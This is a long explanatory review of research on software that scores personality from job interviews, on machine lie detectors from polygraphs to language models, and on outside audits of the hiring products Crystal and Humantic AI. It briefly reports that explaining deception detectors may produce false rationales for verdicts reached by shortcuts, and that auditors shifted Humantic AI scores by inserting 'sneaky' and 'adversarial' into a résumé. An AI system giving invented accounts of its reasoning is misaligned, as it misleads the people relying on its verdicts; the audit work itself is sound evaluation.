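The software scored extraversion consistently well, and its agreement with raters fell only slightly, to 0.64, when the researchers applied the models to new groups. The software agreed with the raters at least as closely as one rater typically agreed with another. That comparison slightly favors the software, because the researchers compared its scores with an average of several raters, which is more stable than one rater's scores. Conscientiousness had the second-best results. The software failed on emotional stability, perhaps because the raters themselves didn't agree much about it.

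SIOP, the American professional society for industrial psychologists, advises employers to be cautious and to have such software assess visible traits "such as agreeableness and extraversion". Extraversion is a sensible choice, but agreeableness is a strange one given the results in the table.

The cues mostly make sense. In all three groups, people scored as more extraverted if they talked more, louder and faster, and if their smiles varied more. Long answers and long words raised the conscientiousness score, and saying "OK" or "yes" a lot lowered it. People who talked about helping scored as more agreeable. Facial and head movements carried only 9% of the weight for conscientiousness, and words carried at least 80% for agreeableness, openness and emotional stability. A vendor could probably drop video for those four traits with little loss.

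### Grades as a test

Hickman and colleagues had no data on job performance, but the students reported their grades, so three ways of measuring conscientiousness can be compared in the same people. Where the table gives two figures, there is one for each group of students. The ranges cover both groups, each scored by two models trained on other people.

| Measure of conscientiousness | Correlation with high school grades | Correlation with college grades |
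| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | 0.22 and 0.25 | 0.08 and 0.20 |
| Human raters | 0.09 and 0.10 | 0.15 and 0.19 |
| Software trained on raters | 0.09 to 0.21 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The questionnaire predicted high school grades best, and the software did worst on college grades. But in one group, the software's five trait scores together accounted for another 2 or 3 percentage points of the variation in high school grades after the researchers controlled for the questionnaires and the raters.

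The software's conscientiousness score also correlated with scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college entrance test, at 0.10 to 0.19, while the questionnaire's conscientiousness score had almost no relation to them. A model that rewards long words may be picking up vocabulary. The human raters also seem to have mistaken verbal ability for conscientiousness, since their ratings correlated with verbal scores at 0.17 and 0.19, and the software may have learned this error from them.

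### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as interviewers

A recruiter can paste an interview transcript into a general-purpose language model and ask for a personality score. This method, known as *zero-shot* scoring, doesn't require the hundreds of labelled interviews needed to train a model. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, by Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, on 685 mock interviews for a management traineeship. Four of the eight interview questions concerned extraversion and the other four concerned conscientiousness.

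GPT-4's scores explained 53% of the variation in trained raters' scores for extraversion, which implies a correlation of at least 0.73. Scores from a smaller model that the researchers had trained on these interviews explained 36%. For conscientiousness, GPT-4's scores explained 11% and the smaller model's explained 23%. GPT-4's figure for conscientiousness rose to about 41% when the researchers had it rate four narrower qualities, such as diligence, and averaged the results. GPT-4's scores explained 18% of the variation in people's own questionnaire answers for extraversion and none for conscientiousness.

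GPT-4's scores were also inconsistent. When it scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.79 for extraversion and 0.61 for conscientiousness. For 145 people who repeated the interview at least seven months later, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.39. Zhang and colleagues cite 0.80 as the recommended minimum for hiring.

The models did worst at judging how well each candidate would suit the traineeship, the task an employer would most want done. Their ratings were stable (0.85 between the two interviews for GPT-4) but explained none of the variation in professional recruiters' ratings. The models were too lenient and gave many candidates similar high scores. If the firm had wanted fewer than ten trainees, under a tenth of the models' choices would have matched the recruiters'. The overlap passed half only when the firm took more than 200 of the 685 candidates,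 and picking 200 at random would give an overlap of 29%. However, the recruiters themselves agreed only moderately with one another.

Candidates' looks biased the language models' scores less than the human raters' scores. Attractiveness had a correlation of 0.25 with the raters' extraversion scores, but 0.12 with those from GPT-4, which saw only the transcripts. The correlation with candidates' self-reported extraversion was also 0.12. However, GPT-4 exaggerated the difference between men and women as much as the raters did. Women's self-reported extraversion was 0.10 standard deviations higher than men's, but the gap was 0.31 in both the raters' and GPT-4's scores.

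### Newer models

Newer language models alone haven't solved the problem. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to score 518 of the interviews that Coifman had used. The correlations between its scores and people's own answers ranged from −0.09 for extraversion to 0.16 for conscientiousness. The highest whole-trait correlation in the earlier study was 0.25, from the older GPT-4.1 mini.

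Other kinds of text give better results. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, the study of Facebook users described earlier found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 for written texts. ChatGPT's ratings of its own confidence had little to do with its accuracy, so a recruiter would gain little accuracy by keeping only the scores it rated as confident.

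The most favourable recent study of zero-shot scoring is *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026). Participants spoke their thoughts aloud or kept daily video diaries, and the models' scores agreed moderately with their questionnaires. The University of Michigan's announcement of the results, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, says AI can predict personality at least as accurately as a person's family and friends. A similar diary study, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, makes this plausible, though it measured psychiatric symptoms rather than personality. The models' ratings correlated with people's own at 0.42, compared with the usual 0.43 to 0.45 for friends, relatives and clinicians.

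But "accurately" here means in agreement with what people say about themselves. A model that has just heard a man describe his day has an advantage on this measure over his wife, who may disagree with him because she has seen how he behaves. Job applicants are also unlikely to be as frank with an employer as they would be in a diary.

Zhu and colleagues got far higher correlations by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing language model further on labelled examples. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews, and its scores for the remaining fifth correlated with people's own answers at up to 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness and 0.42 for neuroticism. The correlation for extraversion was 0.39 in one training run and 0.17 in another, and the correlation for openness was slightly below zero in both.

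A correlation of 0.72 would be remarkable. Even co-workers' ratings agree far less closely with people's own answers, and errors in the ten-item questionnaire would limit the correlation to about 0.83 even for a perfect measure of personality. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, students and other adults, and most of the questions differed between studies. If the groups' average answers to the questionnaire also differed, a model could use a shortcut, identifying a speaker's group and predicting the score from that. Group differences that accounted for half the variation in conscientiousness would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.71.

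Another of their results fits this explanation, since a model needs few examples to learn to recognise a firefighter. A simpler model reached 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people, then fell to 0.48 when trained on all 414. Zhu and colleagues say that the results may not carry over to any single population, and that they come from one split of the data, with only about 104 people in the test set. Checking the correlations within each group would settle much of the doubt.

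Other researchers have found the same advantage for fine-tuning. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of scoring written answers. Zero-shot scoring agreed least with people's questionnaires and fine-tuned models agreed most, though every method showed some validity. Models trained to reproduce ratings of the answers themselves reached an average correlation of 0.83, so software can now judge a piece of writing much as a trained reader would. Answers to questions aimed at a particular trait revealed more than answers to general ones. Older methods do much worse. *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)* (Cronje, 2025) counted keywords in 161 mock interviews and got an overall correlation of 0.29 with trained raters.

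### Evidence about work

Very few of these studies looked at how people behave in a job. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, had a commercial chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults about how they had acted at work. The automated scores agreed moderately with human raters' scores but didn't separate the traits well. They helped predict "organizational citizenship", such as helping colleagues without being asked, even after the researchers accounted for questionnaire scores. Employers need this kind of result, but the participants reported their own helpfulness in the same study, and someone who likes to present herself as helpful could do so in both the interview and the self-report. Typed answers to the chatbot were also much shorter than spoken answers to human interviewers, which left less to score.

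Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested another commercial chatbot, trained on people's questionnaire answers. According to Sylvara and colleagues, its scores improved predictions of academic performance beyond what an entrance test and the questionnaire achieved, but separated the traits less well than the questionnaire did. Auburn University, in *Auburn professor's research shows artificial intelligence chatbot can effectively measure one's personality* (2023), reports that the chatbot does "as well as or better than" self-report measures, a claim that omits this weakness. PsyPost adds in *Understanding ourselves through AI* that the cues such models use can't always be interpreted or connected to any theory of personality.

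### One applicant's score

Suppose one of Hickman and colleagues' better models, trained on raters' impressions, had given the logistics applicant the 72 for conscientiousness. That model's retest reliability is about 0.65, lower than the 0.8 in the earlier example, so two applicants who deserved the same score would get scores at least three points apart about 72% of the time.

Scores from the two best conscientiousness models correlated at about 0.5 with the impressions of raters in new groups. By the formula given earlier, an applicant with an above-median score has a two-in-three chance of ranking in the top half of trained raters' impressions. But the raters' impressions of conscientiousness correlated at only 0.09 with people's own answers. If the software's score is related to those answers only through the raters' impressions, the score and the answers correlate at about 0.5 × 0.09,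 or 0.045, and the applicant has a 51% chance of ranking in the top half based on her own answers.

The recruiter has therefore learned something about how organised the candidate sounds, but almost nothing about how organised she says she is. Her own account could be wrong, and psychologists think outsiders sometimes judge conscientiousness better than people judge their own. The college grades give that idea a little support, but they don't support the software, which predicted them less accurately than did the raters whose judgments it was trained on.

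The scores are easier to justify for extraversion. The software can estimate fairly well how outgoing an applicant seems to strangers, which may be what a firm needs to know when it hires someone to greet customers.

### Questionnaires and human interviewers

Vendors' strongest argument is that employers already rely on poor judgments. A firm that stops using the software will go back to asking applicants to describe themselves or having a manager chat with them for half an hour.

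The software's scores are less consistent over time than a questionnaire's. Hickman and colleagues cite six-year retest correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 for an established questionnaire, while their own models averaged about 0.50 over two weeks. Applicants can fake a questionnaire, but nobody in these studies tested whether they can also fake an automated interview. The extraversion cues suggest that they could, because applicants can quickly be coached to talk more, speak up and smile.

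Vendors have a stronger case when their software is compared with human interviewers. Hickman and colleagues cite a study of 2,060 people whose scores from two interviews a year apart correlated at only 0.26 to 0.35. GPT-4's personality scores were more stable than that over at least seven months. Sylvara and colleagues cite a study in which human interviewers' personality ratings correlated with people's own answers at 0.18 to 0.45. Hickman and colleagues' software also distinguished between traits better than human interviewers had in an earlier study. A model trained on several raters can improve on a single rater because averaging removes individual quirks, though it doesn't remove prejudices that the raters share.

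Most good interviewers aren't trying to measure personality. In a *structured interview*, they ask every applicant the same questions about the job and score the answers against examples agreed in advance. Hickman and colleagues cite a typical agreement of 0.76 between raters for highly structured interviews. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation with job performance at about 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for conscientiousness questionnaires, after statistical corrections. No published result for automated personality scores comes near 0.42. The software may be as good as an unprepared manager, but an employer could instead prepare the manager to run structured interviews.

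Trained interviewers cost money. In the Swiss study on which Sylvara and colleagues modelled their chatbot, two of them spent 30 minutes with each candidate. A firm with 20,000 applicants can't interview everyone this way, so its realistic options for a first sift are a questionnaire, a quick look at the CV, or software. A slightly less valid method could be worth using at that stage, as Hickman and colleagues argue, provided that someone has shown it to be only slightly less valid.

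### Volunteers and products

No jobs were at stake in the mock interviews, though many of Hickman and colleagues' students took them seriously, and some recorded their answers three times or more. Real applicants rehearse harder, which could make the cues less informative. The models could also be biased in ways that Hickman and colleagues did not test, for example against people whose disabilities affect their speech or facial movements.

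The researchers built most of these models themselves, and the figures apply only to those models. HireVue, one of the largest vendors, said in 2022 that it had carried out 5 million AI-based candidate assessments, according to Zhang and colleagues. A good correlation for extraversion in a university's software is not evidence that HireVue's software measures extraversion well. Hickman and colleagues say that vendors should tell their customers which labels and interview questions they trained on and why. Vendors who let customers write their own questions should also show that the scores remain valid when the questions change.

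## Experiments on detecting lies by machine

Researchers have never found a bodily response that occurs only when people lie, and in the cases that matter they seldom know whether someone is lying. In principle, lies should still be easier to study than personality, because a liar knows that his statement is false and every test therefore has a right answer, whereas psychologists can disagree about what a trait such as conscientiousness is.

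Fear raises an honest person's pulse as well as a liar's. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told The Intercept that instruments have been able to measure emotion for decades, but that the weak point is inferring a lie from the emotion. Bella DePaulo and colleagues suggested in a 2003 review that most visible signs of lying are also faint and unreliable.

To know which statements are lies, researchers usually tell volunteers to lie, for example about a staged theft. These volunteers have permission to lie and lose little if they fail, so they may feel neither guilt nor much fear. Police interviews and court testimony have real stakes, but researchers have to work out who lied, often from a verdict or somebody's opinion. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on finding lies in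 text. Only 12% used statements that the researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of a video. In 38%, the researchers assigned people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check what they wrote, and people told to invent a story often borrow from true memories. In another 26%, the researchers inferred who was lying.

The benchmark for lie-detecting machines is how well people detect lies unaided. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Most of these experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. If one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time with no improvement in their ability to detect lies.

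### Polygraphs and voice stress

The polygraph has the longest record, and its results depend heavily on the kind of question asked. In a specific-incident test, the examiner asks about a known event, such as whether the suspect took money from a particular till. In screening, the examiner asks job applicants or staff whether they have ever done certain things. A 2003 report from the US National Academy of Sciences found that polygraphs detect liars at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020).

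The US Department of Defense later put the question to JASON, a panel of scientists that advises it. The panel's report, *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008), accepted that specific-incident tests can tell lies from truth well above chance, but judged the method useless for screening. Much of this difference is probably because a screening question such as "Have you ever mishandled secret papers?" can trouble an honest employee who once left a folder on a desk, and because serious offenders are so rare among staff that false alarms will outnumber them, as at the imaginary checkpoint described earlier.

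Software can now score polygraph charts. It measures how far sweating, breathing and blood pressure change after each question, and turns the differences into a probability of lying. This removes disagreements between examiners reading the same chart, but the software still can't identify why somebody sweated. It is also vulnerable to the methods people have used to beat the polygraph, such as biting their tongue, stepping on a tack or thinking about their worst fear.

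MIT Technology Review reports that Emmanuel Mervilus volunteered for a polygraph test after police in New Jersey accused him of a robbery in 2006. His mother died in the days before the test, and he failed it. At trial, the police lieutenant who tested him said he had never seen anyone show signs of deception and later turn out to be truthful. The judge sentenced Mervilus to 11 years, and an appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury. The lieutenant may have believed this testimony. Innocent people who fail sometimes confess falsely, and guilty people who pass rarely admit their guilt later, so an examiner can work for decades without learning his error rate.

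Voice stress analysers are supposed to detect lies from the effects of stress on the voice. Their makers promised great accuracy at low cost and with little training, and American police departments spent an estimated $16 million or more on them, according to *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, a report to the US Department of Justice. By then the Defense Department's own polygraph institute had tested a leading product, and Janniro and Cestaro (1996) reported in *Effectiveness of Detection of Deception Examinations Using the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer* that its users' decisions did not differ significantly from chance. Hollien and Harnsberger (2008) tested the same system and got hit rates of about 50% to 65%, with false alarm rates that were just as high and often higher.

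The JASON panel called voice stress analysis "useless". It added that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would cost far less and could still persuade people that a working lie detector was present, according to Aftergood's 2021 summary, also titled *Quest for Truth*. Meijer and Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Brandeis University and longtime critic of the polygraph, told The Intercept that the mere threat of a test brings out confessions and scares off dishonest applicants.

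### Faces and eyes

Ekman's theory of micro-expressions holds that a liar's hidden feelings leak out in facial movements that last a fraction of a second. He advised several US agencies and inspired the television series *Lie to Me*, but kept research data secret on grounds of national security, so outsiders couldn't check it. *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, a December 2026 opinion piece in The Skeptic, finds no compelling evidence that the expressions work as he described. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) cites a survey in which deception researchers held the leakage theory in low regard. Meijer's objection that honest suspects are also afraid would apply even to a camera that caught every flash of fear.

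Silent Talker, a program from Manchester Metropolitan University, tracks about 40 "channels", such as the speed of a blink or the angle of the head, and looks for combinations that the liars in its training videos had in common. Jim O'Shea, one of its developers, told MIT Technology Review that the team has no working model of why these combinations should reveal lies and doesn't need one. The program reached at most 80% accuracy in a 2006 study, and the group has published nothing substantially better since. Janet Rothwell, who trained the early version, said that all the interviews concerned a staged theft under the same lighting, and that the program broke down if somebody wore glasses. The training group in a 2018 paper on the system had 32 people. The company says its experiments have had hundreds of participants in total, but some of that work is confidential.

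EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, uses infrared cameras to record a person's pupils and eye movements while she answers questions on a screen. An algorithm turns the recording into a "credibility score". Converus bases the test on the theory that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that the effort shows in the eyes. Meijer objects that if you are asked what you were doing exactly a year ago, making something up is probably easier than remembering.

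Converus claims 90% accuracy for EyeDetect+, a version that adds polygraph measures such as heart rate. Russ Warner, one of its managers, told The Intercept that a study of more than 300 people had found no significant difference between eye responses in the laboratory and in the field. He responded to critics who doubt the link between bodily changes and lying by saying that without such a correlation it would be impossible to tell liars from truthful people. This is circular because it assumes the machine can tell them apart, which is what the critics want proved. One of the company's advisers said in 2020 that there was still little data, mostly from one laboratory, and that he would be reluctant to use the system in the field until others had replicated the results.

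The Pentagon has since run its own tests of eye-movement lie detection. Live testing at the Defense Intelligence Agency had produced mixed results by 2022, according to budget documents described in Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. Officials then commissioned a new scoring algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and planned to collect more data in the field.

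### Heartbeats from a distance

Remote sensors would let an agency test people without wiring them up or even telling them. Keller-McNulty and colleagues reviewed the published evidence on several such sensors and found that most of it did not yet show that the sensors could measure a pulse reliably.

- **Lasers.** A laser pointed at the neck can pick up movements of the skin over an artery from one or two metres away. In the tests, people lay still with a reflective strip on their skin. The engineers reported heart rates close to those from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), but they had used the electrocardiogram to decide which peaks in the laser signal counted as heartbeats. Good agreement was therefore nearly guaranteed.
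- **Radar.** One system followed a person's breathing through a concrete wall 20 centimetres thick. The researchers had told the person to take a breath about every five seconds. For heart rate at ten metres, they published no validation data.
- **Thermal cameras.** These gave the best result. Estimates of heart rate for 34 people at rest agreed closely with a standard contact sensor. But the camera had to be within a few feet, and the subjects had to keep still.

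Even with an accurate pulse reading, the operator would still have the harder task of interpreting it. Keller-McNulty and colleagues point out that 72 beats a minute is restful for an ordinary adult but could be a sign of stress in a trained athlete, so the operator needs to know each person's normal rate. An innocent traveller hurrying to catch a flight also has a raised pulse. The panel found "no compelling evidence" for remote monitoring in real operations, and no scientific evidence that anyone could detect intent or other future behaviour. Sensors have improved since 2008, but they still can't show why a pulse is raised.

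### Lies in text

The results for written and transcribed words are better. Honest people tend to give more detail, and more of it can be checked. Early programs counted such features with word lists, while newer ones convert the whole text into numbers and learn which patterns go with the label "lie". Loconte and colleagues combined results for 3,653 of these models and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4%, after adjusting for unequal numbers of lies and truths. This is 20 percentage points above the accuracy of unaided people and is evidence in favour of detecting lies in text by machine.

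Loconte and colleagues also think that the field has hit a ceiling at 70% to 75%. Trained people working through checklists of verbal cues reach about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach about 71%. An average isn't strictly a ceiling, since some models score far higher. But 25 years of better software have done little to raise it. Language models that researchers had trained further on examples of lies did 3.5 points better than simple statistical models, while general-purpose ones that merely received a prompt did 1.2 points worse. (The literature search ended in March 2025, so it missed the latest models.)

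Many of the scores are also inflated. A quarter of the reports used the most popular dataset, which pairs genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid online workers. A model can score well on it without detecting lies, by distinguishing tourists from paid workers, much as the criminality classifiers could score well by distinguishing the sources of the photographs. Only 24% of the models were tested on a separate dataset. Accuracy was an average of 4.7 points lower in those tests, but in some studies a model trained on one kind of lie, such as false opinions, did no better than chance on another, such as false intentions.

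The review's more detailed estimates call for some caution. Its statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8% for data with the weakest labels, far below a coin toss. Nearly all those data came from everyday online sources, so Loconte and colleagues warn that the calculation can't separate the effect of poor labels from that of the source.

### Familiar speakers and familiar rooms

Video datasets of lies can share a flaw with First Impressions, in which many of the same speakers appear in both the training and test clips. Suppose a dataset has ten liars and ten truthful speakers, with ten clips of each person, and researchers randomly set aside a tenth of the clips for testing. Nearly every test clip will show someone who also appears in the training clips. A program that only memorizes which faces were labeled "liar" will score close to 100% on the test but do no better than chance on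 strangers. A courtroom or studio that appears in both sets of clips can reveal the label in the same way.

Researchers can prevent this by keeping all clips of one speaker, and ideally all clips from one place, on the same side of the train-test split. A split that only balances lies and truths can still put clips of the same speaker on both sides.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested many systems on three collections of true and false statements. The table shows some of their results. The first collection has 121 clips from public trials, labelled by the outcome, so a statement counted as a lie if the verdict was guilty. In the second, volunteers described people they liked or disliked, and each volunteer sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth. The third is the set of hotel reviews with the TripAdvisor problem.

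| System | Court clips | Volunteers | Hotel reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, shown a few labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on the transcripts or reviews | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| RoBERTa, an older language model, trained on the same texts | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Video network, using only the pictures | 82.1% | 54.1% | – |

The video network's accuracy fell from 82% on the court clips to 54% on the volunteer clips, which raises the suspicion that it was recognising faces. That could help with the court clips, where only some speakers appear as both liar and truth-teller, but not with the volunteers, who all appear as both. Miah and colleagues favour the explanation that people on trial show unrehearsed signs of lying, which volunteers can mask. Both explanations could be true. GPT-4o may have had a different shortcut, because the trials were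 public and its training data may have included reports of the verdicts. With 121 court clips, random error alone is about seven percentage points either way.

*DecepGPT* (2026) raises a related worry about newer systems that explain their verdicts. When trained on little data, such a system may rely on a shortcut and then generate a false rationale about the speaker's face or gestures. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the system detected any such cues.

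### Language models as judges

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports the most thorough tests of general-purpose models, using the kind of experiment that psychologists run on people. In 12 studies, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now old, judged whether people in video or audio recordings were lying. It simulated more than 19,000 judges in all. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, for people talking about their friends, and it labelled 72% of those statements true. When students denied cheating, it labelled more than three-quarters of them liars.

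In one study it was right about 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*. A vendor could advertise the first figure. To see what it is worth, one can separate a judge's ability to distinguish lies from its general readiness to accuse:

separation = Φ⁻¹(share of lies called lies) − Φ⁻¹(share of truths called lies),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A judge who can't tell lies from truths scores 0, however often he accuses people. For Gemini the two shares are 85.8% and 80.5%, and the separation is 0.21. For the average person in Bond and DePaulo's data they are 47% and 39%, and the separation is 0.20. The materials differed, so the match is partly luck. Still, the software that seemed so good at catching liars was about as perceptive as an ordinary person and much more suspicious.

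A lie detector that is too suspicious makes many errors when most people are honest. Markowitz and Levine also tested Gemini on a set of interviews that human judges classify correctly more than 70% of the time, which shows that people can exceed their usual 54% with good material. When the set contained a realistic share of liars, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% because it called so many honest people liars.

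Their 2026 paper used four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked whether expert theory would help. Each model judged 700 statements under the guidance of seven theories of deception, with and without passages from the scientific literature to consult, which made 39,200 judgments. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average. The passages made no difference to it. The theories moved accuracy only between 51% and 59%, but they changed the models' suspicions enormously. Models told that liars avoid checkable details called 32% of statements true, while models told that people are mostly honest called 88% true. (Levine devised the second of these theories, and says he took no part in building or scoring the tests.)

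In one set of interviews about cheating, accuracy ranged from 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Publishing only the best combination would make it look like a respectable lie detector. These models are no longer the strongest available, and none was specially trained on lies, so the result doesn't rule out a better system. It does suggest that a general chatbot given an expert's instructions will mostly reproduce the expert's prejudices.

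### What people do with a machine's accusation

A lie detector also changes how its users behave. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, recruited 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and offered £2 for a lie that a reader believed. They trained BERT, an older Google language model, on the 1,536 statements that passed their quality checks. It correctly classified 67% of statements held back from training, including about 81% of lies and 53% of truths. Its separation of 0.94 is far better than people achieve.

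Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They earned 50p for a correct answer, and knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group judged without the algorithm, and another always saw its verdict. People in the other two groups could pay 5p for the verdict, but in one of these groups the researchers withheld it and refunded the money.

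| Judges | Accused the writer | Were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| Always saw the verdict | 30% | 56% |
| Could buy the verdict, but didn't | 20% | 47% |
| Bought the verdict | 58% | 58% |
| Tried to buy it, but got nothing | 28% | 49% |

Half of the writers were lying, but people judging without help accused far fewer than that. About a third of the people offered the machine's verdict asked for it, and most of them followed it. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of those who had asked for it accused the writer, compared with 40% of those who were shown it without asking. The people who asked don't seem to have been unusually suspicious to begin with, because those who asked but received no verdict did not accuse significantly more often than those who never asked.

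The percentages in the table also show that the algorithm led to more false accusations. Without it, judges accused 16% of the liars and 23% of the honest writers. If half of the statements the buyers read were true, they accused about 66% of the liars and 50% of the honest writers. So the algorithm helped them catch about four times as many liars, but they also wrongly accused about twice as many honest people. In a workplace or an airport, where honest people greatly outnumber liars, most of the extra accusations would be false.

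A 2026 experiment, also led by Riccardo Loconte, found the opposite reaction. Setionago (2026) reports in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that 373 people read short accounts of experiences such as a car accident, together with an AI's verdict and its confidence. The better of two AIs was right 90% of the time on its own, but people who used it were right only 76% of the time, because the more confidently it called a statement a lie, the more they resisted. People who used the poor AI were right 57% of the time, compared with 54% for that AI alone.

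But the participants in that experiment hadn't asked for the AI's opinion and nothing depended on their answer, whereas von Schenk and colleagues' buyers had paid for a verdict and could lose money by judging wrongly. In that earlier experiment, too, people who saw the verdict without asking for it usually declined to accuse. A border officer whose employer installs a lie detector may be just as reluctant to accuse anyone, while a manager who went looking for one is more likely to believe it.

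## Outside tests of hiring products on sale

MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found* reports that vendors are reluctant to explain how their hiring software works and that many of the products have had no independent testing. The study by Hickman and colleagues, announced in Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*, doesn't provide that testing because it covered only models the researchers had built themselves.

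An outside auditor can test a product without seeing its code. She buys a subscription, submits an application and notes the score. Then she changes something unrelated to the applicant's personality, such as the résumé's file format or the wall behind the speaker, and submits the application again. If the score changes a lot, the software is responding to that change. The test doesn't require her to know the applicant's actual personality, which auditors rarely have a good way to measure.

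### Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea, Markey and colleagues used this method on Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile (*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, 2022). Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users, and Crystal claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies used it, though neither separated hiring from other uses, such as sales. Humantic AI advertised an accuracy of 80% to 100%, and Crystal advertised 80%, a figure based partly on its users' ratings.

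Both products score applicants on DiSC, which covers dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness and is a version of the classification behind *Surrounded by Idiots*. Humantic AI also scores them on the Big Five. An employer can describe an ideal candidate and have either product rank applicants by how well they match. The official DiSC website, however, warns that DiSC scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

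The auditors recruited 94 graduate students in computing, data science and engineering at New York University. Of these, 92 gave a LinkedIn address, 89 a résumé and 32 a Twitter account. The auditors ran different versions of this material through both products between November 2020 and September 2021. The subscriptions cost about $3,000 in total, so a large employer could easily afford to repeat the audit.

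For each pair of versions, they used a rank correlation to check whether the students stayed in the same order. They also checked whether one version produced higher scores overall, and how far each student's scores moved in total. They took their pass mark from a standard textbook, which sets 0.90 as the minimum correlation for tests used to make decisions about individuals and recommends 0.95. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations among the traits.

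| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or more |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé, 31 days later | Identical scores | 0.96 or more |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

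Crystal's scores changed when the same résumé was a PDF instead of plain text, partly because its steadiness scores fell into two clusters. Nobody scored between 40 and 50, so a trivial change could move someone from one cluster to the other. Two students' scores rose from around 30 to around 60 when they used a PDF, and two others' fell by about half. The auditors write in the longer version of their paper, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, that "having a PDF resume can make you twice as steady". The median steadiness score was 22 or 23 in every run, so an employer who looked only at averages would have missed these changes.

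Humantic AI's scores were stable across file formats, but adding a LinkedIn address to the top of a résumé changed them substantially. For extraversion, the students' ranking with the address had almost no relation to their ranking without it. The auditors found that when a document contained a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI took its information from LinkedIn and silently ignored the résumé. If the document also contained an email address, Humantic AI linked that address to the LinkedIn profile from then on. When the auditors later submitted PDFs that were blank except for the email address, they got the same personality scores back.

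Humantic AI could link an email address to the wrong person's LinkedIn profile. One student had listed contact details for references, and Humantic AI attached one of their email addresses to the student's profile. The auditors also found that submitting a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" changed the score that Humantic AI produced from the linked LinkedIn profile. They did this only to their own accounts, but a rival might be able to do it to someone else's. The website's opt-out didn't seem to work, since the old scores stayed on the dashboard and a new account could still generate fresh ones.

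Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could count as a valid testing instrument. Their pass mark is strict, and some failures matter less than others. Crystal's file-format scores would have passed at 0.80, the minimum that Zhang and colleagues cite for hiring. People also rewrite their LinkedIn profiles over several months, and even a good questionnaire can fall below 0.90 over a few years. But the agreement between résumé and LinkedIn scores would fail at any reasonable threshold. Crystal scored both on the same day, so the source of the text must explain the difference. The Humantic AI figures come from the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, and with so few people, correlations between −0.31 and 0.30 are about what one would expect from unrelated scores.

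The auditors scored the résumés with and without a LinkedIn address about four months apart, so the software could have changed in between. It probably didn't change enough to matter, since identical résumés got nearly identical scores a month apart. The auditors also had to discard the cases in which Humantic AI failed to produce a profile. The students in the audit were similar to one another, which tends to lower correlations, although applicants for the same job are often similar too.

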